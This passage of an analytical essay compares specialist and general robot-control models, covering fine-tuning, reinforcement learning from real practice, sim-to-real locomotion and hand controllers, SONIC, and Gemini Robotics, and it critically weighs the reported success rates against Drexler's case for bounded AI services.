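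Any lasting goal would therefore have to come from the software around the policy. In π0.7, the natural place for one is the step-writing model, which already receives the history of past steps. A developer could give this model a permanent list of aims without changing the weights that control the arms, or could clear its memory after every job. Clearing the memory would keep every job bounded, as in Drexler's account of AI services, so sharing weights across tasks does not by itself produce the kind of agent he argued against.

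## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for single tasks

Developers who need a robot to do one job reliably usually take a general model and adapt a copy of it to that job. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 roughly matched the performance of several such copies with a single set of weights. However, it was trained partly on recordings of those copies at work, so the company had to adapt them first.

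The simplest way to adapt a copy of the pretrained model to one task is to continue behaviour cloning on demonstrations of that task. The robot will still meet situations that the demonstrations don't cover, because a small error puts it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where its next error tends to be larger. To help with this, developers let the robot attempt the task, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the person's corrections to the training data. But a policy that copies slow, remote-controlled movements will be slow too, so some developers add reinforcement learning, which can reward speed directly.

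### How much data pretraining saves

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) tested whether pretraining improves a policy that is then fine-tuned for a single task. The team trained general policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It then fine-tuned a copy for each test task and compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that task's demonstrations.

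The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing, and they tested the policies in random order. Before each attempt, they matched the camera view to a reference image so that every policy started from nearly the same scene. Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of those.

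On tasks that were already in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned copies did better on average, but not on every task. Under normal conditions in simulation, they were significantly better on three of 16 tasks and significantly worse on one. In that task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. When test conditions differed from training, the copies were significantly better on ten of the 16. Pretraining seems to have improved robustness to changed conditions more than it improved peak performance.

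The gains were larger on five long real-world jobs that the pretraining data did not include, such as coring and slicing an apple. The fine-tuned copies succeeded significantly more often on two of the five and got significantly further through four. On one job, setting a breakfast table, a copy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a policy trained from scratch on all of them, which never finished the job. The Toyota team estimated that, in simulation, a copy needed less than 30% of the data to match a policy trained from scratch.

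These savings don't account for the pretraining data. If a specialist needs ten hours of demonstrations and an adapted copy needs three, then by the formula in the first section it would take 1,700 / (10 − 3), or about 243, tasks to offset 1,700 hours of pretraining data. A laboratory with one task benefits only if somebody else has already done the pretraining, as with openly released weights.

The shared model did less well without fine-tuning. In eight comparisons on real robots, it was worse than the from-scratch policy in three and showed no statistically significant difference in the other five. The team later found an error in how it had normalised the pretraining data, which may have lowered these scores. The statistics account only for chance variation between test attempts, and training the same networks again could give somewhat different results.

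### A small specialist against an adapted generalist

In the Toyota study both policies had the same architecture, but a team that wants a specialist can choose a much smaller network. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) used a two-armed robot to compare π0 with ACT, a small policy that outputs action chunks and takes no instructions. For each task, they trained ACT from scratch and fine-tuned a copy of π0 on the same demonstrations, using 200 for folding shorts and 100 for each of the other tasks.

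| Task | ACT, training conditions | π0, training conditions | ACT, new objects and positions | π0, new objects and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a dish | 86% | 87% | 12% | 81% |
| Putting a sponge in a pot | 85% | 83% | 10% | 73% |
| Unzipping a bag | 22% | 67% | 0% | 37% |
| Folding shorts | 0% | 52% | 0% | 43% |
| Average | 48.3% | 72.3% | 5.5% | 58.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ACT was the most stable model under training conditions and that π0 adapted better outside them. The second conclusion is well supported. The first holds at most for the two easy tasks, where ACT tied with π0 and finished a few seconds sooner. (Several of the percentages, such as 87%, are impossible with the stated 50 attempts, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

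ACT also took about a twelfth of the training time. It would be a reasonable choice for one easy job in a fixed setting, which fits Drexler's cost argument for specialists. But moving the objects was enough to lower its average to 17.8%, while π0 still averaged 66.8%.

Pretraining did not guarantee a good result. Two other pretrained models, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, averaged only about 13% under training conditions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on all the tasks together but fine-tuned a separate copy of π0 for each task, which may partly explain the low scores. The models and training settings also differed. π0's advantage may also be unusually large. In simulations with 100 demonstrations per task, NVIDIA reports an average of 45.0% for its GR00T N1 and 33.4% for Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation-learning method.

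### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence adapted its π0.6 model through practice on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, which repeats a cycle of attempts and retraining:

1. The developers fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
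3. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
4. The software uses these estimates to label each recorded action as positive or negative.
5. The developers train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on all the recordings, with the labels as part of the input. When the robot runs, the software always asks for positive actions.

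The label depends on the action's advantage, which measures whether the task went better than expected after it:

A_t = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

The reward r is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. V is the value function's estimate of the total remaining reward, and N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, so V = −1,000. If it predicts 950 a second later, the robot has progressed at the predicted pace, and the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0. If it predicts 900, the advantage is +50. If the robot drops a coffee filter and the prediction rises to 1,200 steps, the advantage is −250.

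During practice, the team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robots' recorded behaviour counted as positive, and labelled every human correction positive. The network still learns from the remaining behaviour, much as π0.7 later learned from sloppy episodes with quality labels.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a more common method for VLAs. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO normally learns from the current policy's own attempts, so it needs new ones after every few updates. Simulators can supply these quickly, and *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which training in simulation reduced the need for further demonstrations. Real robots are too slow to supply new attempts that often. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy with a version of PPO on the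 same stored recordings as RECAP, it folded far fewer T-shirts per hour than the RECAP policy.

The table compares each final model with the version trained only on the task's demonstrations. Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts rather than robot hours, so the hours in the table assume that every attempt lasted the full time limit used for scoring. These hours exclude the original demonstrations and the time people spent resetting the scene.

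| Job | Attempts collected | Approximate robot hours | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 | Throughput up by 50% |
| Varied laundry | 737 | 102 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 843 | 47 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 1,920 | 320 | Throughput doubled |

Throughput here means successful completions per hour. The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every job except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Box assembly slowed after the first round of practice, then improved in the second.

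These are company-reported figures, and every model in the comparison started from broad pretraining. The figures show that practice adds a lot to a general model, but not whether a specialist trained from scratch would have done as well after the same practice.

It is also hard to tell how much the robots learned by themselves. In one experiment, a robot reached 97% success at folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up after two rounds of practice. Amin and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

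### Training a small network on top

RECAP retrains billions of parameters after each round. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, kept the large model fixed during practice and trained a much smaller network to adjust its movements during the most delicate few seconds of a task, such as pushing a network cable into its socket.

The team first fine-tuned π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task. It also trained a small transformer to compress the model's internal results into a single vector, the "RL token". A decoder had to reconstruct the original results from this token, which forced the token to keep most of their information.

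The team then froze these weights and trained two small networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the future reward, Q, from the token, the robot's joint readings and a proposed action chunk. The actor receives the token, the joint readings and the large model's proposed chunk ã, and outputs its own chunk a of ten actions, or a fifth of a second. It learns to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

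where x stands for the token and joint readings. The first part favours movements that the critic expects to succeed soon, and the second penalises the actor for straying far from the large model's proposal. To stop the actor from just copying that proposal, the software hid it in half of the training examples.

Each task took 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. The working time was longer; on the cable task, the new policy overtook the large model after five minutes of data, which took about 40 minutes to collect. A person also had to hand control to the actor at the right moment and mark each success.

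Xu and colleagues report that practice raised success at the delicate part of driving a small screw from 20% to 65%. The large model was already reliable on the easier cable and charger tasks, where practice made the delicate part up to three times faster. Half of the new policy's cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done.

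A copy of the large model fine-tuned on demonstrations and the same human corrections, without reinforcement learning, succeeded about as often on the cable task but was much slower. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a robot perform better than the people who taught it.

It is less clear whether the general model was necessary. An earlier method that trains small networks without a VLA failed on the cable task, but it chose one action at a time, and the RL token method also did badly when restricted in that way. In a cleaner test, the team replaced the token with features from a standard image network, and throughput fell by half. The VLA's features therefore helped, although the resulting actor was highly specialized, handling only 5 to 20 seconds of one task with one fixed instruction.

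### GEN-1 and commercial fine-tuning

Generalist, which trains its models from scratch instead of starting from a VLM, has made some of the strongest claims for adapting models with little data. Its *GEN-1* announcement, from April 2026, reports 99% success on three jobs after about one hour of robot data for each. The company pretrained the model on recordings from devices worn by people, with no robot data, so the model has to learn both the job and the robot's body from that hour.

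| Job | From scratch | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist also says that GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0, and that it folded more than 200 boxes in a row.

The developer reported all of these figures itself and did not say how many attempts were behind each percentage. The from-scratch model was a version of GEN-0 without pretraining, which is a weak stand-in for a specialist. A team training a box-folding model from scratch would probably choose a smaller network and collect more than an hour of data. The improvement over GEN-0 also combines the effects of more pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new run-time software, so the figures don't show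 how much came from broader experience.

Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached a 99% success rate, and that some tasks need a higher one. At 99%, a station that packs 1,000 phones a day would fail about ten times a day.

If one hour is typical, though, adding a task takes very little robot time. Pretraining uses half a million hours of recordings. If a specialist needs ten hours per task and every hour cost the same, pretraining would break even at about 56,000 tasks. An hour with a wearable device presumably costs much less than an hour of steering a robot, which is a large part of the appeal of Generalist's approach.

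According to the investment research firm Sacra, Generalist adapts its base model to a customer's workflow, which it recreates on its own premises using the customer's parts and measures of success. To the customer, the result looks a lot like one of Drexler's bounded services.

### Training the skills back into one model

The Toyota results are good evidence that a model can be extended to new tasks with little extra work once it has been pretrained. But the fine-tuned copies fail the independence test, and an operator with fifty jobs may end up with fifty copies. The RL token method could in principle reduce this to one frozen model with fifty small actors, but in their experiments Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the large model separately for each task.

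Defenders of a single general model can reply that the specialist copies are temporary. Developers can record each specialist at work, add the successful episodes to the general training data, and train one model on all of it. Xu and colleagues describe an existing method, Probe-Learn-Distill, that trains a small network to correct a frozen VLA and can then train the VLA to reproduce the resulting behaviour. Amin and colleagues mention a final generalist trained from scratch but report no results for it. The best evidence that this approach works is therefore π0.7's rough parity with its specialists, which covers only a few tasks.

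Even if this works for hundreds of tasks, someone still has to train the specialists. The four tasks in the RECAP table may have taken up to 500 robot hours of practice in total, and a hundred tasks at that rate would take more than 12,000. The total would be lower if practice at one task improved the others, but Amin and colleagues did not report testing this.

A model that could learn a job from its prompt would need neither retraining nor a separate copy for that job. Gato's context window was too short for this, but Generalist has since tried it with GEN-1.5, which receives one demonstration of a task and attempts it without changing its weights. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks. That is remarkable for a single demonstration but too low for a packing line, so a customer who needs 99% still has to pay for fine-tuning.

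## Walking and dexterous hands: specialists trained in simulation

The general robot models described so far learned mostly from people's demonstrations. Walking robots and many robot hands instead use policies that practise in a simulator through reinforcement learning. Developers then run these policies on a physical robot, often with no further training. Researchers call this sim-to-real training. Most of the resulting controllers are specialists, and some general models now rely on them to keep a humanoid upright.

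### How the training works

Developers start with a reward, a formula that scores every step of the simulation. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a weighted sum of nine terms to train a four-legged robot. The main terms reward moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction, and others penalise high motor torque, jerky movement and collisions. *HuMiT* (2026) describes a reward for a humanoid that copies recorded human movements:

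r = Σ_i w_i · exp(−e_i / δ_i²)

Here e_i is one of the tracking errors, such as the distance between a part of the robot's body and its position in the recording. The weight w_i is the maximum reward from that term, and δ_i sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

The policy then needs a lot of practice. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once on a single graphics chip. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and a robot that fell well short moved back. Steps in the ground rose from 5 centimetres high on the easiest patches to 20 on the hardest. If 4,000 robots each walk for half a second between updates, 1,500 updates amount to about 35 days of walking. Training took about 20 minutes for rough ground and less than four for flat ground. Earlier systems for rough ground had needed between 12 and 120 hours.

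No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, dealt with this by changing the physics in every episode. They trained a robot arm to push a puck while varying 95 quantities, including masses, friction and the delay between actions. The training maximises the expected return, averaged over all these versions of the simulator:

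J(π) = E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σ_t r_t ] ]

Here μ is one set of physical values, ρ is the distribution the software draws them from, τ is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and r_t is the reward at step t. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 on a floor with good grip and 20 on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 75 and 65. If both floors are equally likely, the fast gait averages 60 and the careful gait 70, so training favours the careful gait.

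Randomising too widely can therefore make a robot needlessly cautious. Memory reduces this problem because the robot can use its recent movements to estimate friction and weight. Peng and colleagues found that policies with memory performed better under varied physics than policies without it.

A simulator also provides information that a real robot's sensors can't measure. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this information to train a "teacher" policy through reinforcement learning. The teacher received the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher using only the history of readings from sensors in the robot's body. The student's loss is

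L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the actions of the teacher and the student, l̄ is the teacher's internal summary of the ground, and l is the student's estimate of that summary. When a foot hits a step, for example, the unexpected joint readings help the student estimate what is there.

The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher supplies the right action for every situation the student encounters. This limits the build-up of small errors that affects ordinary behaviour cloning. Lee and colleagues also tried training the student directly with reinforcement learning, but it didn't learn to walk within a reasonable time.

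*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces this approach, known as privileged learning, to a method called "learning by cheating". *SleepWalking* (2026) notes that privileged learning adds training stages and may limit the student to what the teacher represents. Some newer controllers, including HuMiT, do not use a teacher. During training, the simulator's extra information goes to a critic, a network that estimates future reward and can be discarded afterwards. The policy receives only the information it will have on the real robot.

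The trained policy usually outputs target joint angles, and Rudin and colleagues' policy does so 50 times a second. A simple formula at each joint then converts the difference between the target and actual angles into motor torque.

### Early specialists

Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground, such as hills and steps, but their controller also enabled robots to walk through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. In a DARPA competition for robots that explore underground spaces, it controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. With it, a robot could also climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying a 10-kilogram load, although the simulation had never included such a load. But the robot could only trot. The controller also used no cameras, so Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

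*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a five-fingered hand trained entirely in simulation to solve the cube. The software automatically made the randomised simulations harder as training went on. According to Rudin and colleagues, the training took several months. In 2023, Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, beat human champions with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

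### Fast sports and dexterous hands

Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, now competes with professional players. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ace, an arm with eight joints that learned to play through reinforcement learning. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it beat seven ranked professionals, including the world number 26, between February and April 2026.

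According to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026), Sony tried to keep the speed and reach of its robot, Ace, comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it couldn't win just by hitting the ball faster than anyone can return it. But Ace also has nine cameras placed around the court and can measure spin by tracking the logo on the ball. Human players don't have these sensors, so Ace's wins over professionals are good evidence of fast control but weaker evidence of human-like perception.

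Such sports are still much harder for humanoids. In August 2026, a humanoid from the company Galbot rallied with the former tennis champion Zheng Jie but fell on its back after she hit a high ball. It got up within seconds, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the humanoids that played table tennis at the same event had no cameras of their own and depended on ten around the table.

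Robot hands have also improved. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a policy that trained on simulated pen spinning, then learned to spin more than ten pen-like objects from fewer than 50 real recordings. Another policy uses two hands to twist the lids off unfamiliar bottles, and a third controls grip force on a real hand without real-world training.

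These specialists are mostly separate policies, each trained for one skill. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) notes that sim-to-real training has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots but not yet of dexterous hands, and attributes the difference to poor touch sensors and inaccurate models of the motors.

### Why simulation leads here and demonstrations lead in the kitchen

Walking is fairly easy to simulate well enough for training. The robot has to stay upright and keep moving, and it can correct a bad step with the next one, so a policy can cope with mud even if the simulator didn't model it. In laundry folding, the task is to get the cloth into a particular shape, so errors in simulated cloth do much more harm. A household policy also needs realistic images of many objects, whereas Lee and colleagues' robot crossed a forest without using any images.

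Even for walking, randomised physics doesn't cover everything. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a humanoid could crouch and keep its balance on a soft mattress, but would have needed dedicated training to walk on it steadily. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) found that first training a network to predict a robot's movement on randomised simulations brought no improvement on the real robot, probably because real disturbances, such as extra weight, change the robot's movement in patterns that random variation rarely produces.

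Rewards are also harder to write for some tasks than others. A simulator can measure speed and balance exactly, but it is hard to write a formula for a tidy kitchen. Language models may help. According to the hands survey, a system called Eureka uses a language model to write and revise rewards, and these outperformed expert-written ones in 83% of 29 simulated environments. Training would still require a realistic simulated kitchen, however.

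Demonstrations of these skills are also difficult to record. Someone steering a humanoid by remote control would struggle to react in time to stop a fall, and someone steering a robot hand often can't feel what its fingertips touch. Videos of human hands don't include contact forces or commands that a robot could execute. Simulation software can record every force and reset the pen automatically, even if the robot drops it a million times.

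Researchers increasingly combine the two kinds of training, and the most general humanoid controllers are trained this way. Recordings of people can show what a movement should look like, and reinforcement learning can then find the motor commands that produce it on a robot whose limbs and weight differ from a person's.

### One controller for many movements

NVIDIA's SONIC is a single network that makes a humanoid robot follow almost any human movement. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained it on 611 hours of motion capture covering 8,447 kinds of movement, including walking, dancing and boxing. They adapted the recordings to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and simulated the robot on 128 graphics chips for seven days. The reward measures only how well the robot follows the recording, so they didn't have to write a new reward for each skill.

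The largest version has 42 million parameters and runs on the robot's own computer, where it makes 50 decisions a second, each taking one to two milliseconds. It completed all 124 movements in simulation, then 123 of them on the real robot with one attempt at each. The feet were least accurate, with an average position error of 54 millimetres on the real robot, compared with 29 in simulation.

Luo and colleagues emphasise that performance rose with more data, a larger network and more computation. In simulation, the largest version followed 99.6% of movements of kinds absent from training, while a version with only 1.2 million parameters followed 98.0%. The drop in failures from 2.0% to 0.4% matters for a heavy machine that works near people. Still, even the small network can manage thousands of movements, whereas robot models that follow spoken instructions need billions of parameters.

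Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a specialist controller trained to walk at a commanded speed. At commanded speeds of up to five metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs and OpenHomie in 86. They conclude that varied data helps a general controller more than specialisation helps a narrow one, which seems too strong for a single comparison. OpenHomie failed mostly above two metres a second, a speed that a robot handling objects indoors rarely needs. The two controllers' errors in following the commanded speed also cross over at around that point, which suggests that OpenHomie was more accurate at lower speeds. A comparison with a walking specialist trained with similar computation over the full range of speeds would be more informative.

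SONIC still does well on most of the four tests. It can follow a new movement without retraining, more varied data improved its performance on unfamiliar movements, and it learned from human recordings without copying specialist policies. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) presents a controller that also follows unfamiliar dances on a real robot, but the controller fails the independence test because it was distilled from expert policies trained in simulation. SONIC's generality is narrow in another sense, because it has no camera input and relies on something else to choose its movements.

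Other controllers generalise across bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) describes one policy for 4,096 body variants from 16 families of humanoid. The policy receives a description of the body it is controlling. In simulation, it kept following recorded movements for 30 seconds in 98.3% of tests on bodies sampled from the training set and 93.5% of tests on unfamiliar variants. Those variants came from the same 16 families, so this doesn't show that the policy could control a completely new humanoid. *DexFormer* (2026) applies a similar idea to hands, but its policy has to infer which hand it is controlling from the hand's recent movements.

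### One hand policy against ten specialists

In *UniDex-ViTac*, Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) make a rare direct comparison between a general hand policy and specialists. They used reinforcement learning to train ten specialists, each to pick up one object, such as a mug or a power drill, with an arm and a four-fingered hand. Each specialist started from movements taken from videos of people and learned to correct them. They then recorded 1,000 successful simulated attempts for each object and trained one general policy to copy all 10,000. An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the object by at least 20 centimetres and holds it for three seconds.

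| Policy | Main inputs | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, reinforcement learning | True object position, mass and friction, contact forces, human reference movement | 94.3% |
| One shared policy, reinforcement learning | The same | 56.0% |
| One general policy, imitation | Depth-camera points, joint positions, one touch signal per fingertip | 68.3% |
| The same without touch | Depth-camera points, joint positions | 55.5% |

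The specialists and the general policy differed in more than weight sharing, so the 26-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of sharing weights. The specialists received exact information from the simulator and a human movement to follow. The general policy had to find the object with a depth camera, had only an on-or-off touch signal from each of its four fingertips, and learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could lower the score even for a policy that picks up only mugs.

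The shared reinforcement learning policy is a closer comparison because it had the same inputs, reward and network settings as the specialists. It trained for ten times as many updates as each specialist, which gave it about as much training per object, but it still scored 38 points lower. Interference between objects could explain much of that gap, although the 56.0% comes from the end of training and the other figures come from a separate final test. Sharing weights may therefore have reduced performance by more than the 26-point gap suggests, at least with this training method. Measuring the effect of sharing weights on imitation would require training ten separate copies of the general policy, one per object, with the same camera and touch inputs.

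The specialists also could not have reached their 94.3% on a real robot, because they need information that only the simulator provides. The general policy ran on a real arm and hand without further training, sending 20 commands a second, and succeeded in 73 of 110 attempts, including 31 of 50 with objects it had not trained on. A version without touch succeeded in 60 of 110, so touch probably helped, but the difference could be chance.

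Like π0.7, the general policy still needed specialists during its development, but these took fewer resources to train than π0.7's, which had to practise on real robots. Training all ten specialists in simulation and recording their attempts took about two days on one graphics card.

### A general model on top, a balance controller underneath

A common way to build a household humanoid is to have a vision-language-action model choose the movements and a controller trained in simulation carry them out, as Figure did with Helix 02.

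Luo and colleagues built a stack of this kind by connecting a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 to SONIC. For most tasks, GR00T, the larger model, outputs 78 numbers. Fourteen set the hand joints, and the other 64 form a "motion token", a compressed description of how the whole body should move. SONIC combines the token with the robot's joint readings and recent movements to produce the joint targets.

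The stack succeeded 75% of the time on average across five tasks, with 10 to 20 attempts at each task or object. It did best at walking to a table and putting an apple on a plate, at 90%. The hardest task was to pick up a can, walk to a bin, open it with a foot pedal and throw the can in, which the robot did in six of ten attempts. To work the pedal, the robot must balance on one foot and coordinate its hands and legs, so a simple command such as "walk forward" would not be enough.

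The form of the commands passed between the two parts made a large difference. When the larger model had to output explicit body poses instead of motion tokens, its average on three tasks fell from 68% to 27%, and it failed all ten attempts at the can task. Luo and colleagues think that small errors in the poses grew into large errors in the movement. A robot with a capable planner and a reliable controller can therefore still perform poorly if the commands between them are hard to learn.

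SONIC is also more like one of Drexler's services than the fast network in Helix is, since that network works only with Helix's System 2. SONIC can take movements from a gamepad, a virtual reality headset, a video, a text prompt or music, because separate encoders turn them all into the same kind of token. Its developers also tested it alone before they connected it to other systems. The combined system fails the independence test, since the general model could not keep the robot upright by itself. But it depends on a fairly broad service that many other programs can use.

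### Will the lower layer survive?

Speed is the most obvious reason to keep the balance controller separate. A large model is too slow to respond to a shove, and an action chunk planned before the shove can't account for it. Faster chips would help the large model, but they would also speed up the small network, which would still need much less compute.

Training is another reason to keep the controller separate. The walking example above involved 150 million decisions. That is practical with a small network that reads joint angles, but would take far more computation if every decision required camera images and a pass through a large model. Developers can also test a separate controller by pushing and tripping the simulated robot thousands of times, then reuse the controller without repeating all those tests whenever they retrain the model above it.

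The argument for absorbing the controller into a larger network is that a network with both camera input and fast control could adjust a robot's steps directly. SONIC has no camera input, so the slower model has to detect a loose cable on the floor, choose a safe movement and express it as a token, which may lose some of the detail needed to place a foot precisely. Developers wouldn't have to train the larger network from scratch, because it could learn from recordings of the existing controller, much as the UniDex-ViTac generalist learned from its specialists.

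With this kind of distillation, the robot would no longer run a separate controller, but developers would still have to train one. The combined network would probably need a small, fast part for the reasons of speed above. It would then look a lot like Helix, and other models could no longer use the balance controller.

In the lower layer, broader controllers are already replacing narrow ones. Lee and colleagues' controller accepted commands for little more than direction and turning, and could only trot. SONIC walks, crawls, kneels and boxes with the same weights, so developers have much less reason to train a separate controller for each. The most likely outcome over the next few years seems to be that a broader controller replaces these narrow ones but remains separate from the model that interprets instructions. A jointly trained model that recovered from shoves and slips as reliably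 as SONIC, without a separately trained controller underneath, would be good evidence against that forecast.

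## Frontier multimodal models in control of robots

Almost every robot-controlling network described so far learned from recordings or simulations of movement. Developers can also use a general AI model such as Gemini or Claude, which has had little or no such training, to control a robot. The same weights that answer questions and write software would then also control the robot, so one model would replace many in a fairly strong sense. How strong depends on how the developers connect the model to the robot.

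### Skills, programs and direct control

The general model can call ready-made skills, such as "grasp the cup", and leave other software to carry them out. Google's SayCan (2022) had a language model choose each skill by weighing how useful it seemed and how likely it was to succeed. PaLM-E worked similarly. The model can change its plan after every skill, but the robot can only do what the skills allow.

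The model can instead write a control program before the robot starts. Code as Policies (2023) had a language model write Python programs that called existing functions for perception and movement. These programs can check the cameras and repeat a failed step, but the model is not involved while they run.

The model can instead stay in the loop, commanding a movement, receiving new images and deciding what to do next. In the Apple paper *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) call this an agentic manipulation policy.

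Suppose a cup tips over as the robot reaches for it. A model that calls skills can only call the grasp again or choose another skill on its list. A program written in advance recovers only if it contains code for a fallen cup. A model in the control loop can use the new image to plan a sideways grasp, but the robot has to wait for the plan.

### Gemini Robotics, from 2025 to 2026

Google has kept reasoning and movement in separate models through four versions of Gemini Robotics. It introduced the first two models, both based on Gemini 2.0, in March 2025. Gemini Robotics was a VLA that controlled the robot directly. Google's Japanese announcement, *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, describes Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") as a model with strong spatial understanding that roboticists could connect to their own programs.

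In version 1.5, released in September 2025, the reasoning model began to plan for the VLA and call other tools. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it could, for example, search the web for local recycling rules to sort rubbish. The VLA could still do some planning itself by splitting a long task into shorter segments. Google DeepMind (2025) claimed that the VLA could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without a specialised version for each robot.

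Version 2 followed in July 2026. Earlier versions had moved only a humanoid's upper body, but *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". In one demonstration, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin at the bottom. Parada does not say whether a separate fast controller, like those in the last section, still keeps the robot balanced. A smaller VLA runs on the robot itself, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

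Google's own success rates for version 2 are much less even than the demonstrations suggest. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists them:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a trash bag | 44% |
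| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* also gives the low figure of 36% for screwing in a bulb and attributes it to Google DeepMind's own charts. The gap between the two light-bulb tasks makes sense because the robot has to line up a new bulb with the thread, while a bulb already in its socket is lined up. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the robots were slow and that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao called true dexterity a distant goal.

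The reasoning model, ER 2, also has trouble judging how far a task has progressed. Innovation Post reports that it chose the correct one of five progress bands (such as 0–20% complete) 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It did much better at identifying when an action should end, scoring 91.3%, and this is probably the ability a planner needs most.

In November 2026, Google announced version 2.5. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, drawing on a report by Ars Technica, says that success rates rose by 30–100% over the previous version in tests covering more than 200 tasks, and that the robots worked 20–30% faster. These gains are relative, so if they applied to the light bulb, 36% would become 47–72%. Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, but a relative gain on figures like those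 in the table does not establish that.

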